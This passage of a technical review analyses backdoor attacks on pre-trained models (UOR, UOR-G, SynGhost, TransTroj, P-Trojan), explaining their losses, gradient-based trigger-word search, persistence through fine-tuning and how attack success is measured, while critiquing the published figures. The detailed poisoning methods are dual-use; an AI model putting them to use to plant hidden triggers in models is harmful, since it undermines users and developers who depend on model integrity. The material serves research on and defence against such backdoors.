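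Du and colleagues acknowledge that no spread chosen in advance can suit every way of tuning a model. UOR clearly failed in one of their own tests, on detecting toxic tweets. Its three triggers each produced their label on about 99% of texts, but the label was the same for all three.

### SynGhost: sentence structure as the trigger

UOR still inserts odd words, which a reader or a filter may notice. *SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with UOR, keeps the contrastive training but uses sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing model rewrites ordinary text into one of five grammatical patterns, and the training treats each pattern as one class and clean text as another.

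Training minimises the equally weighted sum of three losses, $\mathcal{L}_c$, $\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$. $\mathcal{L}_c$ again keeps clean outputs close to those of a frozen copy, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is a contrastive loss over the six classes. Its published denominator contains only texts from other classes. This should not change the ideal arrangement, since *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that a closely related loss also has its minimum at a collapsed simplex.

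The term $\mathcal{L}_a$ is new. It helps the model detect sentence structure, which is a much subtler trigger than a rare token because two sentences with the same structure can differ in every word. During training, two small auxiliary classifiers are attached to the layers of BERT that encode syntax. One learns to tell the patterns apart and the other to tell rewritten text from clean text, which makes these layers represent the differences more clearly. Adding $\mathcal{L}_a$ proved essential for long texts. It raised the success rate by 74 percentage points on IMDb film reviews and 45 on AG News, but by only 3 on a set of short offensive posts. Contrastive training alone is evidently not enough when the trigger is hard to detect.

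Cheng, Du and colleagues tested SynGhost on 17 tasks, and its average success rate was between 85% and 100% on each. POR exceeded 80% on 11 of the tasks and NeuBA on three. POR did slightly better than SynGhost on three tasks, including two on offensive language. SynGhost's advantage was largest for long texts and for tasks with many labels. On Lingspam, a collection of emails, it succeeded 86% of the time and POR 53%. POR inserts a few words, which make up very little of a long email, whereas SynGhost rewrites the email so that the trigger structure appears throughout.

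In these tests the user trained only the upper part of the model, which makes a backdoor lower down more likely to survive. This may also explain why accuracy fell on clean text. On QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, it fell from 84% to 65%, and NeuBA and POR caused similar drops. Cheng, Du and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of trainable parameters and report that it shrinks to between one and two points when the user trains more of the model.

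SynGhost's coverage of labels was good but uneven. The paper scores coverage by counting the triggers that work, but for each label it counts no more than an equal share of them, rounded up. Judging by the scores, the triggers reached both labels every time on tasks with two labels. On IMDb reviews, a plot of the outputs has three patterns in the negative region and two in the positive.

On AG News, which has four topics, the average success rate was 99.95%, so all five patterns worked, but the coverage score was only 60%. An equal share is two triggers per topic, and five working triggers can score three out of five only if four produce one topic and the fifth produces another, so the attacker could produce only two of the four topics. Contrastive training had separated the patterns in the pre-trained model, but the user's fine-tuning put most of them in the same region.

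Cheng, Du and colleagues note that the paraphrasing model restricts which structures are available and how natural the results sound. They also note that they tested no model with more than 1.5 billion parameters and did not extend the attack to text generation.

### TransTroj: imitating a real class

UOR and SynGhost both move the representations of triggered texts away from those of clean ones, but do not control which label the triggered texts receive. TransTroj, an attack on image models described in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), instead gives triggered images representations like those of ordinary images from a class chosen in advance. If the encoder produces the same output for a picture of a car with the trigger as for a picture of a dog, any head that recognises dogs will label the car a dog.

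The attacker downloads up to ten reference images of the class and averages their outputs to get a reference vector $r$. Training then has two stages. The first leaves the clean encoder $F$ alone and searches for a trigger $t$, a faint pattern over the whole image, that already moves outputs towards $r$:

$$\max_{t}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}d\big(F(x\oplus t),\,r\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert t\rVert_\infty\le\xi$$

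$\mathcal{D}_s$ is a set of unlabelled images, $x\oplus t$ is an image with the trigger added, and $d$ measures similarity, for example by the cosine. The bound $\xi$ limits how much any pixel can change. The second stage keeps the trigger and trains a poisoned encoder $\tilde F$:

$$\max_{\tilde F}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}\Big[d\big(\tilde F(x\oplus t),\,r\big)+\lambda\,d\big(\tilde F(x),\,F(x)\big)\Big]$$

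The second term serves the same purpose as UOR's $\mathcal{L}_c$. Wang and colleagues call the two goals pre-indistinguishability and post-indistinguishability, because triggered images should resemble the target class both before and after the encoder is poisoned.

This design addresses both the choice of label and forgetting. The user's data contains no triggers, but it may well include examples of dogs. Fine-tuning on those examples keeps teaching the model to associate this region of the output space with "dog", which maintains the region the backdoor relies on. The first stage helps because the resemblance does not depend entirely on poisoned weights that fine-tuning could overwrite.

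Wang and colleagues tested three image encoders on six tasks. TransTroj's success rate was at least 91% in all 18 combinations and above 99% in most of them, while NeuBA's was at most 82% in any of them. Over 20 passes of fine-tuning on one dataset, TransTroj's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 98.7%. On another dataset, NeuBA's fell from 97% after the second pass to 46% after the twelfth. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed within a percentage point of the original, but it dropped by about 3.5 points for two of the encoders on a task involving pet breeds.

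TransTroj requires the attacker to know more about the user's task than UOR, which requires no guess about the labels. TransTroj needs no access to the user's dataset, and one poisoned model with "sunflower" as its target worked on three different datasets, but all three had a sunflower class. If the task lacks the target class, the attacker still has to find out by trial which label the trigger produces. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the attack as fully task-agnostic.

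It is also unclear how well the idea would work for text. The first stage changes pixel values by small amounts, which is not possible with words. The attack depends on these changes, since its success rate fell considerably when Wang and colleagues tightened the limit on them. The nearest equivalent for text is BadCSE, a 2022 attack that ties triggered texts to the outputs of sentences the attacker has selected. According to Du and colleagues, its success depends entirely on that selection, and it does not transfer to arbitrary tasks.

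## Finding trigger words by gradient search

TransTroj tunes its image trigger by making small changes to pixel values, but a word can't be adjusted in small steps. UOR-G, the version of UOR that searches for its trigger words, instead uses the gradient to estimate which other word would make a better trigger.

### Why ordinary gradient descent does not work on words

A model receives each token as an embedding. BERT has about 30,000 of these, each a point in a 768-dimensional space. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to a trigger's embedding, just as it does for the weights. A small step against that gradient would lower the loss, but the new point almost certainly wouldn't be the embedding of any token, so nobody could type it. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) warn in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that this kind of descent can produce solutions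 that exist only in the embedding space.

The search can round the new point to the nearest word, but after a small step that is often the word it started from. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and found that it converged more slowly than the method they adopted.

Testing every word exactly takes too much computation. UOR-G searches about 5,000 words for triggers, and each test means running the model on a batch of texts. There are about 21 billion ways to pick three triggers from these words, and about $2\times10^{43}$ ways to pick 15.

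### Estimating the effect of a swap

The usual shortcut comes from *HotFlip*, in which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for small edits that make a text classifier fail. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the current trigger word $t$, and $e_w$ that of a possible replacement $w$. If everything else stays fixed, the loss is a function of the embedding in that position, and a Taylor expansion around $e_t$ gives

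$$\mathcal{L}(e_w)=\mathcal{L}(e_t)+(e_w-e_t)^{T}g+\tfrac12(e_w-e_t)^{T}H(e_w-e_t)+\dots$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $e_t$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves the estimate

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(e_w-e_t)^{T}g$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues reached the same formula by another route. They represented a character as a one-hot vector $x$, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the current character. Swapping $a$ for $b$ adds −1 in one place and 1 in another, so the first-order change in the loss is

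$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_a}$$

The embedding is the sum of the rows of the embedding table, each weighted by its entry in $x$. By the chain rule, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_w=e_w^{T}g$, so the difference becomes $(e_b-e_a)^{T}g$.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give $g$, and scoring each candidate then takes only a dot product. The term $e_t^{T}g$ is the same for every candidate, so $e_w^{T}g$ is enough to rank them. *CamoDocs* (2026), which applies the method to attacks on document retrieval, also drops $e_t^{T}g$.

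HotFlip attacks one text at a time. It made a classifier that reads news stories character by character assign at least 90% probability to a wrong label on more than 90% of the test texts, while changing at most 10% of the characters in each. Wallace and colleagues instead averaged $g$ over a batch of texts to find a phrase that works on all of them. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, although nobody had tampered with the model.

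Both attacks need a label to aim at, and an attacker who does not know the task has none. Du and colleagues solve this by using the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_p$, which requires no task labels, as the quantity to reduce. For the $i$-th trigger, the best replacement according to the estimate is

$$t_i=\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{V}}\,(e_w-e_{t_i})^{T}\,\nabla_{e_{t_i}}\mathcal{L}_p$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the list of permitted words.

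*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the formula defensively, to choose word changes that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training an unauthorised copy.

### An example with three invented words

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current trigger sits at $(0,0)$, and the loss at a point $(x,y)$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\tfrac12\big[(x-2)^2+(y-1)^2\big]$$

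At the current trigger, the loss is 2.5 and the gradient is $(-2,-1)$. The table compares the estimated and true effects of switching to each of three invented words.

| Word | Embedding | Length of step | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dax | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.71 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| wug | $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.71 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| fep | $(4,\,3)$ | 5 | −11 | +1.5 |

For "dax", for example, the estimate is $0.5\times(-2)+0.5\times(-1)=-1.5$. The estimates are close to the true values for the two nearby words but badly wrong for "fep", which ranks first even though it raises the loss. The estimate for "fep" would put the loss at −8.5, which is impossible because this loss is never negative.

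The error comes from the curvature term. For this loss, the term is half the square of the step's length, so it is 0.25 for the short steps and 12.5 for the long one. The loss falls at first in the direction of "fep", as the gradient indicates, but it starts to rise again well before the step ends.

This problem also occurs in practice. Su and colleagues compared the estimated ranking of swaps with the true ranking on a text-retrieval model. The estimate ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. The estimate is therefore more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing a single swap, and most later methods compute the exact loss for several of the top candidates. Wallace and colleagues found that considering more candidates greatly improved their results.

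Other researchers have tried to improve the estimate itself. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) averaged the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, which worked better than using the gradient at the current token alone. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a search for tokens that a language model cannot process properly, kept the steps short by applying the estimate only to the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. It then tested the best eight exactly. The whole-word version of HotFlip also allowed only short steps, but it did so to preserve the sentence's meaning, which does not matter when choosing a trigger.

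### Choosing the triggers together

The best replacement for one UOR trigger depends on the other triggers, because $\mathcal{L}_p$ is lower when their outputs are farther apart. The estimate for each trigger holds the others fixed, so two triggers can both receive replacements that move their outputs to the same place.

Suppose the representations lie on a circle. Clean texts are at 0°, and two triggers also start there. The estimate gives two candidate words for each trigger. Trigger 1's candidates would move it to 180° or 120°, and trigger 2's would move it to 180° or 240°. The table gives the exact loss for two texts per class and a temperature of 0.5.

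| Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 1.61 |
| 180° | 0° | 0.76 |
| 120° | 0° | 0.81 |
| 180° | 180° | 0.76 |
| 180° | 240° | 0.44 |
| 120° | 180° | 0.44 |
| 120° | 240° | 0.18 |

The best point for either trigger on its own is opposite the clean texts. If both move there, however, the loss is no lower than if only one had moved, because the two triggers coincide. The best pair places each trigger at its second-best point, with the three classes evenly spaced around the circle.

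Du and colleagues take the top $k$ candidates for each trigger and use beam search to look for a good combination. The search builds combinations one trigger at a time and keeps only the best few partial combinations at each stage, a number called the beam width. With a width of 1, the search in this example would fix trigger 1 at 180°, since 0.76 is lower than 0.81, and would end with a loss of 0.44. With a width of 2, it would keep both options for trigger 1 and find the pair with a loss of 0.18.

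Beam search can miss the best combination, but it takes far less computation than trying them all. With ten candidates for each of 15 triggers, there are $10^{15}$ combinations, while beam search with a width of 5 computes the loss at most 750 times. Du and colleagues do not give their values for $k$ or the beam width.

They also compare UOR only with and without the whole search, so beam search's contribution is unknown. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search made little or no difference when they attacked classifiers but helped substantially with reading comprehension. Their search chose adjacent words in a phrase, where each word can change the effect of the next. UOR's triggers never appear in the same training text and interact only through the loss, so the earlier results may not apply.

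Another approach replaces each word choice with adjustable probabilities over the vocabulary, which allows ordinary gradient descent. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) takes this approach because replacing tokens one at a time overlooks how they depend on each other. But Jones and colleagues' token-by-token search found more examples of the behaviours they were auditing for than a probability-based method did.

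### Why the search comes before the training

UOR-G runs the search on the clean model and then trains the backdoor with the chosen words. Alternating between search and training would waste training, since each change of word would discard part of what the model had just learned. It would also make the search favour the current words, because the model would already have begun to respond to them.

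Adding a single word to a text has little effect on a clean model's output. Zhao and colleagues found that a text with a trigger added had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, while two different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of only 0.65. $\mathcal{L}_p$ is lower for the opposite pattern, in which different texts with the same trigger have similar outputs and versions of one text with different triggers do not. With three triggers and two texts, and assuming that versions of one text with different triggers also have a similarity of 0.97, the loss for a triggered text is about 2.26. It would be 1.95 if all the outputs coincided and 0.35 for an ideal simplex.

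No choice of rare words is likely to bring the loss near 0.35 on a clean model. Most of the separation must come from training, and the search only improves the starting point. It tends to select words that already shift the representation away from that of ordinary text, and in different directions from one another. TransTroj's first stage similarly searches for a trigger that already has some of the desired effect on a clean encoder.

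Searching first also has a drawback, because it ranks words by their effect on weights that the attacker is about to change. A word with little effect on the clean model might become an equally good trigger after training. Du and colleagues argue that hand-picked words are inherently limited as triggers for learning output representations, and that the search makes the later training more effective. The success rates on BERT support this on average, but not for every task.

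Searching for triggers without training the model would probably not be enough against an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers on pre-trained models without changing the weights, and the triggers did not work after conventional fine-tuning. UOR-G can use words with a weak natural effect because training strengthens that effect.

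### Rare words, whole words and fragments

Du and colleagues limit the search to the 5,000 least frequent words in the model's vocabulary. Common words carry risks of forgetting and accidental triggering, but $\mathcal{L}_p$ does not penalize them, so the search could choose one without this limit. The researchers also remove word fragments, so every trigger is a complete word.

The published triggers for BART nevertheless include the beginnings and endings of longer words, as well as runs of punctuation. The XLNet list also appears to contain word fragments, possibly because tokenizers mark fragments differently. BERT's tokenizer marks every piece that continues a word, so these pieces are easy to filter out. BART's tokenizer marks the pieces that start a word, so the first piece of a split word has the same mark as a complete word. A filter designed for BERT would miss both the beginnings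 and the endings.

A list of word frequencies can also make a fragment look rarer than it is. The ending of a long word rarely stands alone, so it ranks as very rare, but the same token appears in the model's input whenever the full word does. Some of these triggers may therefore occur in users' data more often than the limit was meant to allow.

Fragments also cause a technical problem because the search picks tokens but an attacker has to insert text, which the tokenizer may split into different tokens. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted the trigger back into text and tokenized it again after each swap. They found that this mismatch rarely affected their search.

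The published lists give some evidence that the search adapts to the model. For each of BERT, BART and XLNet, three or four of the six triggers in the shorter list also appear in the list of 15. The lists of different models have no ordinary words in common. Of the 15 hand-picked words, one remains for BERT, one for BART and none for XLNet. However, the models have different vocabularies, which limits how much their lists could overlap. The two searches on each model may also have started with some of the same words, which could explain part of the agreement between them.

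### P-Trojan: searching for persistence

P-Trojan, which Cui and colleagues published in December 2025, searches for triggers that are likely to survive fine-tuning, a property UOR's search does not measure. It attacks models that generate text, and the attacker chooses both the task and the output in advance. In the main tests, the task was sentiment classification on SST-2, and the output was a fixed sentence refusing to answer.

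P-Trojan also chooses its trigger before it trains the model. Let $G_b$ be the gradient of the loss on triggered texts and $G_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean ones. The search looks for the trigger $\tau$ that maximises their cosine similarity:

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_{\tau}\,\frac{G_b^{T}G_c}{\lVert G_b\rVert\,\lVert G_c\rVert}$$

It uses a gradient method derived from HotFlip to shortlist replacement tokens, then computes the exact similarity for sampled combinations of them. It then does ordinary supervised training on clean and triggered texts.

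Like RIPPLES, P-Trojan tries to stop clean training from working against the backdoor, but it does so by choosing the trigger instead of adjusting the weights. Cui and colleagues support the idea with a bound on the backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_b$ after fine-tuning changes the parameters $\theta$ by $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta+\delta)\le\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^{2}-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos(G_b,G_c)$$

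$\Delta$ is the largest permitted size of the change, $G$ is a limit on the size of the gradients, and $\beta$ and $\upsilon$ are positive constants. Cui and colleagues conclude that perfectly aligned gradients prevent the backdoor loss from rising. The bound guarantees this only for changes small enough that $\Delta\le 2\upsilon G\cos(G_b,G_c)/\beta$. If $\beta$ and $\upsilon G$ are both 1, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.4 in size at a cosine similarity of 0.20, and up to 1.2 at a similarity of 0.60. Fine-tuning over several epochs may go well beyond these limits.

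On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ordinary trigger that faded had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and the P-Trojan trigger that lasted had 0.60. The P-Trojan trigger might have lasted because the gradients agreed more closely, or simply because it was found by search. To separate these explanations, Cui and colleagues also tested a trigger optimised only for attack success. The table gives the success rates after clean fine-tuning.

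| Model | Ordinary trigger | Optimised for attack success | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 4% | 77% | 100% |

Both kinds of optimised trigger worked 100% of the time in every model before further fine-tuning on mathematics and programming. Afterwards, triggers optimised for attack success worked between 15% and 29% of the time, while P-Trojan's still worked 99% or 100% of the time. The quantity that the search optimises therefore clearly affects how well triggers survive further fine-tuning.

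That last result depended on the user mixing clean SST-2 examples into the later training. Without them, P-Trojan's success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%. This fits the theory, because gradients that align on SST-2 may not align on programming tasks.

Cui and colleagues also conclude that optimising the trigger becomes more important as models grow, since the ordinary trigger reached only 46% on Qwen2.5-1.5B even before fine-tuning. But their tests differed in trigger length as well as model size, with three tokens for the smallest model, 15 for the 1-billion-parameter model and ten for the largest.

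A later study of agents that write software supports the principle. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors of roughly equal initial strength and found that those whose gradients agreed better with clean training survived better. Their method adjusts the model's weights, not the trigger, to improve both strength and agreement. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

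### Coverage or persistence

The two searches address different weaknesses of a backdoor. UOR-G looks for a set of triggers whose outputs lie far apart, so that they reach as many unknown labels as possible. A word that scores well on this measure can still lose its effect during fine-tuning. P-Trojan looks for one trigger that training on clean data will reinforce. It does not spread triggers over different labels, because the attacker has already chosen the output.

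P-Trojan's objective does not carry over directly to UOR's setting. Calculating $G_c$ requires clean examples with correct answers, and a task-agnostic attacker has neither the user's labels nor the classification head. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot predict the user's later fine-tuning but has clean data for the task under attack. The restriction to rare words is the only part of UOR-G's search aimed at persistence.

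## How success is measured, and the results on BERT

The success of an attack such as UOR-G depends on how reliably each trigger produces its label and on how many of the task's labels the triggers cover together. Du and colleagues defined a separate measure for each, because triggers can be perfectly reliable and still cover few of the labels.

### Success by trigger and success by label

Suppose an attacker has planted $n$ triggers and the user's task has $k$ labels. Each trigger $i$ has a label $y_i$, the one the fine-tuned model predicts most often when the trigger is present. Its attack success rate, $\text{ASR}_i$, is the share of triggered texts that receive this label. T-ASR is the average over triggers:

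$$\text{T-ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ASR}_i$$

L-ASR is the average over labels, using only the best trigger for each:

$$\text{L-ASR}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\text{ASR}_c,\qquad \text{ASR}_c=\max_{i:\,y_i=c}\text{ASR}_i$$

A label that no trigger produces counts as zero. The average label coverage (ALC) is the share of labels for which $\text{ASR}_c$ is at least 75%.

The table applies these measures to three invented spam filters. Each contains three triggers, and each cell gives a trigger's label and success rate.

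| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Trigger 3 | T-ASR | L-ASR | ALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | not spam, 100% | not spam, 98% | not spam, 96% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Filter B | not spam, 100% | spam, 98% | spam, 30% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Filter C | not spam, 100% | not spam, 98% | spam, 60% | 86% | 80% | 50% |

In filter A, every trigger works almost every time, but all three produce "not spam". The L-ASR is $(100+0)/2=50\%$, the maximum for a two-label task when all the triggers produce the same label. Filter B has a weak third trigger, which lowers T-ASR to 76% but doesn't affect L-ASR or ALC because trigger 2 already produces "spam" reliably. In filter C, the only trigger for "spam" works 60% of the time, so that label counts partially toward L-ASR and not at all toward ALC.

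Both patterns occur in real results. In an earlier version of the UOR paper, POR-2's three triggers had a T-ASR of 100% and an L-ASR of 50% on SST-2, like filter A. UOR's six triggers had a T-ASR of 83.3% and an L-ASR of 100% on AG News, as five perfect triggers and one useless one would.

L-ASR is the most informative of the three measures for a targeted attack. It equals the success rate of an attacker whose target label is picked at random and who uses the best trigger for that label. This assumes that the attacker has already identified that trigger by querying the finished system.

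### What a model without a backdoor scores

A success rate means little without knowing what a clean model would score on the same texts. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* counts only texts whose true label differs from the trigger's:

$$\text{ASR}_c=\frac{\text{number of texts misclassified as }c}{\text{number of texts that do not belong to }c}$$

Du and colleagues do not write this exclusion into their formula, but their results imply it. An unmodified BERT had a T-ASR of 9.4% on SST-2. If they had counted every text, a word with no effect would have scored about 50%, because about half the sentences already have the label assigned to that word.

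A clean model still scores above zero because the measure counts its ordinary classification mistakes as successes. On most tasks, these mistakes add a few percentage points, but the clean BERT scored 76% on HateSpeech, where the model must detect hateful posts.

The likely reason is that hateful posts are rare in this dataset. If a word has no effect, the model's most frequent prediction is the more common label, "not hateful", so that label is counted as the word's target. The word's success rate is then the share of hateful posts that the model misses even without the word. If one post in ten is hateful and the model misses 76% of those, the misses reduce its overall accuracy by only 7.6 points. This is consistent with the accuracy of models on this task, which was about 91%.

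A T-ASR of 100% on HateSpeech is therefore only 24 points better than no attack at all. One way to correct for this is to ask what share of the remaining texts the trigger changed:

$$\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{1-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the clean score is 76%, a trigger with a success rate of 88% has changed 12 of the remaining 24 percentage points, or half of the texts it could have changed. Du and colleagues publish the clean scores but do not subtract them from the success rates.

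L-ASR is less vulnerable to this problem because words with no effect all tend to get the more common label, which leaves the other label with a score of zero. For example, a clean BART had a T-ASR of 70% on HateSpeech and an L-ASR of 36%.

### The test on eleven tasks

Du and colleagues tested BERT on 11 classification tasks. Six have two labels: SST-2 and IMDB (sentiment), Enron and Lingspam (spam), and Twitter and HateSpeech (toxic language). AG News has four labels, SST-5 and Yelp have five grades of sentiment, Yahoo has ten question topics, and DBpedia has 14 kinds of encyclopaedia entry.

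The experiments compared UOR and UOR-G with NeuBA, POR-1 and POR-2. The attacks used three triggers for tasks with two labels, six for tasks with four or five, and 15 for Yahoo and DBpedia. Each trigger was inserted three times, at random places in the text. The reported results are averages over five runs of each experiment.

The table gives L-ASR for four of the tasks, with POR-2 representing the fixed vectors.

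| Task | Labels | Triggers | POR-2 | UOR | UOR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| AG News | 4 | 6 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Yahoo | 10 | 15 | 24.1% | 43.5% | 75.8% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 15 | 33.9% | 52.9% | 74.7% |

On Yahoo, an attacker with POR-2 could make the model predict a randomly chosen topic about a quarter of the time, while an attacker with UOR-G could do so about three-quarters of the time. Learning the vectors raised L-ASR by 19 points on both Yahoo and DBpedia. Searching for the trigger words added another 32 points on Yahoo and 22 on DBpedia.

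The backdoors hardly affected accuracy on clean text. In the earlier version of the paper, the model with UOR-G scored 94.4% on AG News, 74.2% on Yahoo and 99.1% on DBpedia, compared with 94.0%, 74.7% and 99.1% for a clean model.

Optimisation did not help on every dataset. On IMDB, all three attacks reached both labels, and UOR-G, the most heavily optimised, had the lowest score. On AG News, the word search could not improve on UOR's 100%. UOR without the search did badly on Twitter, where its three triggers all produced the same label.

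Du and colleagues observe that their attack's advantage grows with the number of labels and attribute this to the more even spread of the learned vectors. Spread is probably only part of the explanation, because weak triggers also lower L-ASR. In the earlier version, POR-2 and UOR both had a T-ASR of about 50% on Yahoo, so a typical trigger failed about half the time, while UOR-G had a T-ASR of 95%. Much of the search's benefit on that task evidently came from making the triggers more reliable.

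### The universality scores

Du and colleagues sum up each attack in a single universality score. POR-2 gets 48.0, UOR 68.8 and UOR-G 83.6. Averaging L-ASR over the 11 tasks instead gives quite different numbers, about 61.8, 81.5 and 91.1 respectively.

The published scores can be reproduced from the tables only by weighting each task by its number of labels:

$$U=\frac{\sum_t k_t\,\text{L-ASR}_t}{\sum_t k_t}$$

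where $k_t$ is the number of labels in task $t$. The 11 tasks have 50 labels in total. Since L-ASR is already an average over a task's labels, $U$ is the average of $\text{ASR}_c$ over all 50. DBpedia makes up 28% of the score and Yahoo 20%, while the six tasks with two labels make up 24% between them.

Either average is defensible. The plain average estimates how well an attacker would do on a task picked at random from the 11, and the weighted average estimates how well they would do on a label picked at random from the 50. But most of the tasks have two labels, and a reader could easily mistake a score of 48.0 for POR-2's typical performance on a task.

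The choice of average also affects how large the improvements look.

| | Weighted by labels | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| POR-2 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| UOR | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| UOR-G | 83.6 | 91.1 |
| Gain from learning the vectors | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| Further gain from searching for words | 14.8 | 9.6 |

The attacks rank in the same order in both columns, and the gain from learning the vectors barely changes. The gain from the word search shrinks by a third, because the search helped most on the two tasks with the most labels.

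The attacks' average results on the other tasks can also be calculated from the two averages and the results for AG News, Yahoo and DBpedia. On the six tasks with two labels, L-ASR averaged roughly 75% for POR-2, 91% for UOR and 99% for UOR-G. An attack would score 75% if its triggers worked every time but reached both labels on only three of the six tasks. On the two tasks with five labels, the averages were roughly 48% for POR-2, 77% for UOR and 79% for UOR-G, so the word search made little difference there.

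UOR-G's 99% means that it reached both labels on all six tasks, which is better than even spacing would explain. In the simple model, the boundary between two labels passes through the middle of the clean texts and is equally likely to face in any direction. Three triggers spaced evenly from each other and from the clean texts then have a 50% chance of reaching both labels on one task, and a one in 64 chance of doing so on all six. The searched words may help in a way that the model leaves out. The choice of learning rate for planting the backdoor may also have contributed. Du and colleagues picked it by grid search, which means trying several values and keeping the best. If they judged the values by the attack's success on these tasks, the published results are the best of several attempts.

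### The same experiments in an earlier version

The earlier version of the UOR paper covers ten tasks on BERT. It has no results for Yelp, and its second test of toxic language uses OLID, a set of offensive posts, instead of HateSpeech. The two versions describe nearly the same design, so comparing them gives some idea of how stable the results are. The table gives the earlier version's L-ASR, rounded to whole percentages.

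| Task | Clean | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 | UOR | UOR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11 | 37 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| IMDB | 4 | 46 | 50 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Enron | 2 | 2 | 46 | 49 | 80 | 97 |
| Lingspam | 2 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 49 | 90 |
| Twitter | 6 | 11 | 49 | 50 | 48 | 100 |
| OLID | 23 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| AG News | 2 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 47 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
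| Yahoo | 1 | 5 | 40 | 28 | 39 | 87 |
| DBpedia | 0 | 9 | 11 | 28 | 26 | 58 |
| Average | 6 | 30 | 48 | 49 | 65 | 89 |

POR-2, UOR and UOR-G rank in the same order by average score in both versions, which supports the paper's main conclusion. Scores on individual tasks changed a lot. UOR-G went from 75% to 99.7% on AG News, from 87% to 76% on Yahoo and from 58% to 75% on DBpedia, while UOR went from 26% to 53% on DBpedia. In the earlier version, UOR without the search did no better than the best fixed vectors on five of the ten tasks.

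Changes this large are surprising if each figure is an average over five runs. Part of the reason may be that the runs did not vary the most important factor. In the earlier version, the triggers worked at least 99% of the time in nine results on two-label tasks. L-ASR was 50% in four of these and above 99% in the other five.

When the triggers are this reliable, a single run gives an L-ASR of about 50% if the triggers share a label and about 100% if they don't. If they had shared a label in some of the five runs but not in others, the average would have been about 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and none of the nine averages was. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that a NeuBA trigger's label changes with the random seed used in fine-tuning. Either the labels were unusually stable in these experiments, or the repeated runs shared whatever determines the labels, such as the seed. Either way, five runs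 give hardly more information about coverage than one.

Single results are therefore weak evidence. POR-2's 75% on AG News means it reached three of the four topics, and one more would have brought it level with UOR. Du and colleagues publish no standard deviations for these results, so it is also unclear whether UOR-G's four-point deficit on IMDB is meaningful. UOR's lead on Yahoo and DBpedia is more convincing because it is large in both versions.

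### POR-2 with some of its vectors missing

Du and colleagues tested POR-2 with incomplete sets of vectors. POR-2 is designed to use every combination of signs, so a complete set has 4, 8 or 16 vectors. They gave each attack 3, 6 or 15 triggers, which left out one or two of POR-2's vectors each time.

With two labels, one missing vector can halve the score. Suppose the head's score is $s=v_1+v_2+1$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values in the two blocks of the vector, and a positive score means "spam":

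| Vector | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 3 | spam |
| $(1,-1)$ | 1 | spam |
| $(-1,1)$ | 1 | spam |
| $(-1,-1)$ | −1 | not spam |

Together, the four vectors reach both labels. Without $(-1,-1)$, the other three reach only "spam", and L-ASR falls from 100% to 50%.

The loss should usually be smaller with more labels. The coverage expected from triggers that produce labels at random is again a rough baseline.

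| Labels | Complete set | Coverage | Set in the test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
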